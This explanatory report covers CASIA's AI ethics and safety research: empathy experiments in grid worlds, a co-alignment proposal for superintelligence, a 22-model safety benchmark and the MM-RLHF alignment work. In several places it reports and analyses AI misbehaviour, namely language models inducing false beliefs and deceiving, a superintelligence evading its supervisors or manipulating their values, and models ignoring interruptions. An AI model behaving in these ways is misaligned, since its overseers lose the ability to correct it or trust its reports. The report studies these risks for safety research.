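Replacing the ordinary units with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons produced similar behaviour, and the researchers describe the method as essentially independent of the model. This independence could make the method more widely useful. It also means that the altruism comes from the reward formula, not from brain-like neurons.

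### From grid worlds to language models

Very little of this carries over to large language models yet. The vat agent sees the whole board, including the other agent's position, and chooses among six actions. It can learn what being trapped is like by getting trapped. When a language model advises somebody on a divorce, nobody can list the possible situations, "doing nothing" is hard to define, and the model has never been through anything comparable. Tong and colleagues leave language models to future work and acknowledge that their agent doesn't understand human morality.

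A different problem with the theory-of-mind result is that language models may already have the ability. A paper on superalignment by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cites research in which language models understood false beliefs, induced them in other agents and carried out deceptive strategies. The ability took careful engineering in a grid world, but it had appeared in ordinary language models without making them safe.

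The experiments suggest that a system should value other people's options as well as its own. They also show that helpful behaviour proves little in a test unless the system has to give something up to help. Whether the design idea works in a language model is still an open question, and experiments in grid worlds can't answer it.

### The co-alignment proposal

The 2025 paper, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, sets out the group's plan for much more powerful systems. Most superalignment research works in one direction, from human values to the machine. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, defines the problem as learning from unreliable labels on tasks too complex for human experts to label well. One approach is to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues think this may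 fail with superintelligence, which could deceive its supervisor and might see no reason to keep learning from it.

The researchers want to combine outside oversight with values that the system develops itself. Automated tools would look for places where the system's values differ from people's, explain the cause and correct it. People would make the final decisions and set limits that the system must never cross. The system's own values would develop through the sequence in Zeng's slides, in which a sense of self leads to empathy and then to morality. The researchers cite the vat experiment as an early step. They insist that this work has to start while people can still control AI, and compare it to bringing up a child.

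People would have to change as well. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to outgrow conventional human values, so they want people and AI to work out shared values, starting with the group's symbiosis principles. They admit that even this would not guarantee harmony.

The hardest problem for the plan is verifying a system's values. In the vat world, anybody can see the agent's concern for others in the formula, but values that a system develops for itself come with no formula. A system that understands people well enough to empathise with them also understands what they hope to see. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell whether a superintelligence has truly internalised human values, and that a system could use its theory of mind to evade oversight.

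Their answer is outside oversight, with interpretable tools and fixed limits. But they want inner values because they expect human oversight to fail against a superintelligence, so each half of the plan relies on the other where it is weakest. The answer is more convincing for the early period, when people could still check a system's values. The system would then have to keep those values while it improved itself, and the paper includes no experiment on that.

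Mutual adaptation makes checking even harder. If human values are supposed to shift as people live with AI, a manipulative system could pass the test by changing the values of the people judging it. The proposal needs a way to tell whether people have learned something from an AI or have merely been worn down by it, but does not provide one.

### Testing language models

The group has made more concrete progress on measuring the safety of today's models. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 language models on 94 kinds of risk, from privacy to loss of human control. Safety researchers wrote many of the initial test cases, a language model expanded them into more scenarios, and people checked the results. The group also adapted existing tests. In most areas, another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

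Some tests compare a model's behaviour in two settings. To measure flattery, the researchers took multiple-choice questions, added a line in which the user favours a wrong answer, and checked whether the model chose that answer.

The scores are the percentage of responses judged unsafe, so lower is better:

| Area | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, asked for directly | 0% (three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5) | 11.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
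| Robots and physical safety | 9.0% (GPT-5.2) | 69.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Social behaviour, such as deception and manipulation | 22.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 65.7% (GLM-4.7) |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | 12.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 67.5% (Doubao Seed 1.8) |

Developers have clearly worked hardest on the first row. Scores in the other rows vary so much that calling any one model the safest means little, since Claude Haiku 4.5 has the best score on catastrophic risks and the worst on robots. The most common failing among the catastrophic risks was encouraging people to depend too heavily on AI, on which 17 of the 22 models scored above 80%.

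One test, which bears directly on human control, measures whether a model obeys when somebody interrupts its task. Tong and colleagues report violations in 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% for GPT-5.2. Two other entries in the same column (0.11 and 0.09) appear to be fractions rather than percentages, so the column needs to be read with some care.

The scores are more useful for finding weak spots than for estimating danger. The catastrophic-risk tests consist of questions about scenarios, and what a model writes about a power grid may differ from what it would do with access to one. The social tests count bluffing and feints as unsafe, and every model feinted in at least 75% of cases, but the scenarios were designed to bring out such tactics. The group had only 20 cases of its own for each social risk, so a single answer could move a score by five points. GPT-4o was also one of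 the models tested, so it judged its own answers. All the models date from early 2026 or before.

The researchers' data don't support their conclusion that greater capability reduces safety. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning, which was less safe overall than the original. But on catastrophic risks Speciale did better, at 36.7% against the original's 56.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% against 61.2% for the much older GPT-4o. These figures fit better with what Zeng told Guangming Online nine months later, that safety need not reduce performance much.

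None of the 22 models had been trained with the group's empathy methods, so the benchmark can't show whether those methods would help. The models also didn't include CASIA's own Zidong Taichu.

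## How the ethics and safety work sits beside NLPR's capability research

CASIA's research on making AI more capable, which produced Zidong Taichu, is much older than its ethics research. Much of the capability research took place at NLPR.

### From NLPR to MAIS

The Chinese government began planning NLPR, one of its first state key laboratories, in 1984, and it opened in August 1987. Its researchers worked on pattern recognition theory, computer vision, and speech and language, according to CASIA's *模式识别国家重点实验室* (2016), a profile in the academy's bulletin. By 2016 they were publishing more than 200 papers a year.

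Baidu, Tencent and Lenovo used NLPR's speech synthesis in their products. The laboratory's work on iris recognition, which identifies people by the coloured ring around the pupil, led to a company, 中科虹霸 (Zhongke Hongba). Mines, banks, police and justice agencies used the company's technology on a large scale. NLPR also built a biometric database that reached more than 10,000 research institutions in 120 countries.

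CASIA later formed MAIS by merging two long-established state key laboratories, according to slides that MAIS's director, Qiao Hong, prepared for a water resources conference (*人工智能技术应用与社会创新机制*, 2023). Qiao doesn't name the two, but credits MAIS with China's earliest research on pattern recognition and complex systems. They are very likely NLPR, whose field is pattern recognition, and the State Key Laboratory of Management and Control for Complex Systems, which CASIA also hosted (*Derong Liu*, Academia Europaea).

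The merger had happened by 30 May 2023, when MAIS invited outside researchers to apply for project funding, according to a notice on CASIA's home page, 中国科学院自动化研究所. A 2024 affiliation record in CiNii, a Japanese research database, still lists a Center for Biometrics and Security Research under the old name, NLPR.

Qiao counts more than 1,000 people at MAIS, over 45% of them doctoral students. The ethics centre's team page lists seven research fellows. Even without the doctoral students, MAIS is far larger than that group, so any influence the ethics centre has on MAIS would have to come from very few people.

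### Zidong Taichu

CASIA's best-known AI models come from a research centre that began work in 2020 under Wang Jinqiao, a specialist in visual recognition. Wang's team released the first Zidong Taichu model in 2021. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) repeats the claim that it was the world's first model for text, images and audio with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. MindSpore's *From Perception to Cognition*, a promotional page from an AI software project, presents combining text, images and audio as the key to general AI. CASIA has therefore been home to at least two approaches to general AI, and Zeng has criticised more conventional systems for lacking real understanding.

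Three organisations now share the work. The centre at CASIA does the theory, an institute called Wuhan AI Research does the engineering, and a company sells the products. Wang is CASIA's deputy chief engineer, heads the Wuhan institute and chairs the company.

The current version, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, became open-source on 15 September 2026, according to a brief from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经, *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026). It has about 9 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the number reported for the 2021 model. Its developers designed it to help robots understand physical space. For example, a robot clearing a table must locate a cup, detect anything in the way, and recognize the same cup from a new angle.

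The model came first in its size class on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding. On one of them, MindCube-tiny, it scored 78.27, almost 21 points above Qwen3.5-9B, according to 甲子光年's *物理AI拐点已至* (2026), an enthusiastic article from a Chinese technology outlet. The model answers simple recognition questions directly and uses extra rounds of internal processing for harder ones, such as rotating an object.

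The developers also published a detailed plan for producing training data, so that robot makers and factories could adapt the model to their own work. The steps that 甲子光年 lists include removing duplicates, filtering out poor images and training on problems with checkable answers. None of the listed steps is a safety test, although an article about a product launch would be unlikely to mention one.

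### Where Zeng's groups belong

The paper that introduced BrainCog lists Zeng under both CASIA's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence and NLPR, but his co-authors only under the research centre. According to the 2016 profile, CASIA set up the centre in 2015 mainly from NLPR, so the co-authors also had an indirect link to NLPR.

The research overlapped too. An NLPR team helped produce an atlas that divides the human brain into 246 areas. BrainCog's simulation of the human brain also has 246 areas, almost certainly the same ones.

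Cheng-Lin Liu was NLPR's director in 2016. In 2019, by then a vice-president of CASIA, he exchanged the memorandum with Huw Price at the opening of the China-UK ethics centre. So at least one senior figure in capability research knew about the ethics work from the beginning and formally supported it.

It is less clear where Zeng's groups belong now. In January 2025 the science ministry approved another state key laboratory, for brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence. It grew out of an older neuroscience laboratory and draws on CASIA and SIAT, a research institute in Shenzhen, according to SIAT's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026).

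The BrainCog Lab would fit well in the new laboratory, whose host is a brain science centre that CASIA helped to found in 2015, the same year CASIA set up its own brain-inspired research centre. But SIAT's description doesn't list research groups, so Zeng's membership is only a guess. If he did move there, his group would now belong to a different state key laboratory from NLPR's successor, and the ethics work would be more distant from computer vision and biometrics than it was in 2022.

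### Faces, irises and classrooms

Zeng's group has written about NLPR's kind of research. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*, credit facial recognition with helping to find missing children and catch criminals, then set out its risks. Leaked face data is worse than a leaked password because people can't easily change their faces. The technology also makes mistakes. Of 2,470 matches by a system that the South Wales Police used, 2,297 were wrong.

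They argue that other biometric methods carry similar risks. Software can work out a person's sex from their gait with over 95% accuracy, so a camera that records only how people walk could still help somebody discriminate.

They cite a US government evaluation of iris recognition in which accuracy was highest for white people and lowest for Asian people. That would matter to a company selling iris recognition to Chinese police, but they don't say whether the evaluation included the company's software. They also cite another study's accuracy figures of 96.67% for men and 86% for women. Its title refers to "gender classification", so the figures probably show how well software guesses a person's sex, not how well it recognises an individual.

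Their firmest objection is to face and emotion recognition in classrooms, after a Chinese university and the company Megvii caused a public argument over it. They doubt that software can read a student's feelings from points on a face. They add that students might act for the cameras and teachers might focus on the statistics instead of the students. They conclude that such uses "should not be supported", and warn that the same technology could spread to factories and offices.

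For biometrics in general, they propose six technical measures:

- more accurate and robust models
- stronger data security
- smaller differences in accuracy between groups of people
- informed consent, with a way to withdraw data later
- training methods that protect privacy
- ethical design and risk evaluation throughout a system's life

Most of these would improve biometric systems and make them easier to accept, but none would stop a laboratory from developing them or a company from selling them to the police.

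Letting people withdraw their data is the most demanding measure. Zeng and colleagues point out that deleting a record from a database is the easier part, because a model trained on the record may still contain information from it. Even deletion can be hard with NLPR's biometric database, because CASIA would have to contact every institution that has a copy.

Zeng and his three co-authors, all at CASIA, criticise or discuss Megvii, Amazon and Microsoft, and mention a report that Microsoft had deleted its public face dataset, but they never mention NLPR's database or the iris company. The omission doesn't prove that anybody put pressure on them, since a short paper about public controversies will tend to use cases from the news. Still, they passed up an obvious chance to apply their principles to their own institute.

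### Alignment work by capability researchers

Researchers at CASIA outside Zeng's groups also work on safety. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used human judgements to improve models that answer questions about images and video. The team came from CASIA, the video company Kuaishou and several other organisations. Tieniu Tan, who had chaired NLPR's academic committee in 2016, was an author, but Zeng was not. CASIA presented the project on its home page as a "new paradigm" for alignment.

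The researchers selected about 30,000 questions, of which roughly 2,000 concerned safety, and collected answers from several leading models. More than 50 people then spent two months scoring and ranking the answers on whether they were helpful, described the image accurately and were ethical. This produced more than 120,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

Zhang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, which writes a critique of an answer and then gives it a score. They also used the pairs to train the question-answering models themselves, by a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the method tracks

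Δ = log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)]

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. Δ grows as the probability of the better answer rises relative to that of the worse one. Training minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β affects how strongly each pair of answers changes the model.

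Their change was to let β depend on how much better the better answer is. If δ is the gap between the two reward scores, then

β = β₀[1 + *w*(1 − e^(−*k*δ))]

They set β₀ to 0.1. If *w* and *k* are both 1, a pair of nearly equal answers (δ = 0.1) gets a β of about 0.11, while a pair with an obvious winner (δ = 3) gets about 0.195. The clearer pair then has nearly 1.8 times as much effect at the start of training. This reduces the damage from pairs that the annotators may have ranked wrongly.

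The results for LLaVA-OV-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, were mostly good:

| Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, average of six tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Attacks using obscene text (lower is better) | 60.4% | 10.6% |
| Targeted adversarial attacks (lower is better) | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| Identifying risks (higher is better) | 82.0% | 76.0% |

Zhang and colleagues write that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half, but this is true only of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the two smaller models, the average fell by less than a third. The researchers also assembled the safety test themselves, so it may favour the problems they had trained the models to avoid.

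The same training improved conversation and, to a lesser extent, most other abilities. This gives some support to Zeng's claim that safety need not reduce performance much. It also makes safety research hard to separate from capability research, because Zhang and colleagues present alignment partly as a way to make models more capable.

Zhang and colleagues rely on the kind of human feedback that Zeng expects to fail with superintelligence, but people can still judge whether a present-day model has described a photograph correctly or helped with something dangerous. For the models CASIA can train today, Zhang and colleagues have better evidence of a safety benefit than the BrainCog Lab has for its empathy methods.

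### Who could stop a project

Zeng chairs the academy's ethics committee for information technology and AI, and has been a member of the AI committee of China's national body for science and technology ethics since 2020, according to BrainCog Lab. These positions could let him influence CASIA's projects more directly than a paper could.

It is unclear whether either committee can block a project, or whether the academy's committee or the ethics centre has ever reviewed work at NLPR, at MAIS or on Zidong Taichu. A useful record of such a review would include what the reviewers asked for and what the developers changed.

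Timing and organisation would limit even a strong committee. The iris company was already supplying police and justice agencies by 2016, and work on Zidong Taichu began a year before Zeng became the academy committee's chair. Taichu is now partly engineered and sold outside CASIA, at the Wuhan institute and the company. A reviewer at CASIA might approve theoretical research but have no say over the robot that a customer later builds with it.

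### The newer safety bodies

CASIA has since taken on a more formal role in safety research. It leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. Beijing unveiled the laboratory at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference. Its staff come from AI, psychology, brain science, ethics and systems science. Liu Chao, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, is deputy director, and three more researchers from that university are core fellows.

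The laboratory's aims closely resemble Zeng's co-alignment proposal. According to the Liu Chao Lab, they include "alignment based on external supervision and internal mechanism" and harmonious coexistence between superintelligence and people. The laboratory also plans to test its methods on frontier models, a large step beyond grid worlds. These tests could give safety researchers a practical role in model development if developers involve them before a model is finished.

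Zeng's newer posts, at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and at Renmin University, give him a platform that doesn't depend on CASIA. That could make it easier for him to criticise CASIA, but he may also hear less about its projects in their early stages.

### Early influence or borrowed credibility

There is a good case for having ethics researchers inside an institute that builds AI. They can understand the technical details and hear about a project before it has customers, when it is still easy to change. Engineers may also listen more readily to someone who builds AI too. Zeng had the right connections for this at CASIA, and MM-RLHF shows that capability researchers there will spend months on a safety problem. But nothing in that project can be traced to Zeng. Training models on human preferences was already common elsewhere, so the team had plenty of reason to do it without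 an ethics centre nearby.

The ethics work may improve CASIA's reputation without changing what the institute builds. CASIA endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, which ask developers to control risks, and can cite an ethics centre with partners in Cambridge. But the group's facial recognition paper did not cover NLPR's biometrics, and the group's benchmark did not include Zidong Taichu. Researchers may find it easier to examine other organisations' products than those of the institute that employs them.

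The second view fits the evidence on power better, because Zeng's groups are not known to have stopped or changed any CASIA project. But that doesn't mean CASIA set up the centre for show. NLPR's iris technology was selling well before the centre existed and evidently didn't need its approval. Zeng has also called publicly for slowing AI development, which CASIA would be unlikely to want from someone hired to improve its image. A simpler explanation is that the ethics and capability researchers have mostly left each other alone.

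Zeng's group could easily change that by running its benchmark on the newly released ZDTaichu5.0-9B. The model is open-source, so the group wouldn't need to ask Wang's team for access. The benchmark's section on robots and physical safety would be the most useful, since the new model is meant for robots. Publishing a bad score for CASIA's own model would show some independence, but it wouldn't be enough to prevent the harm, because developers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.
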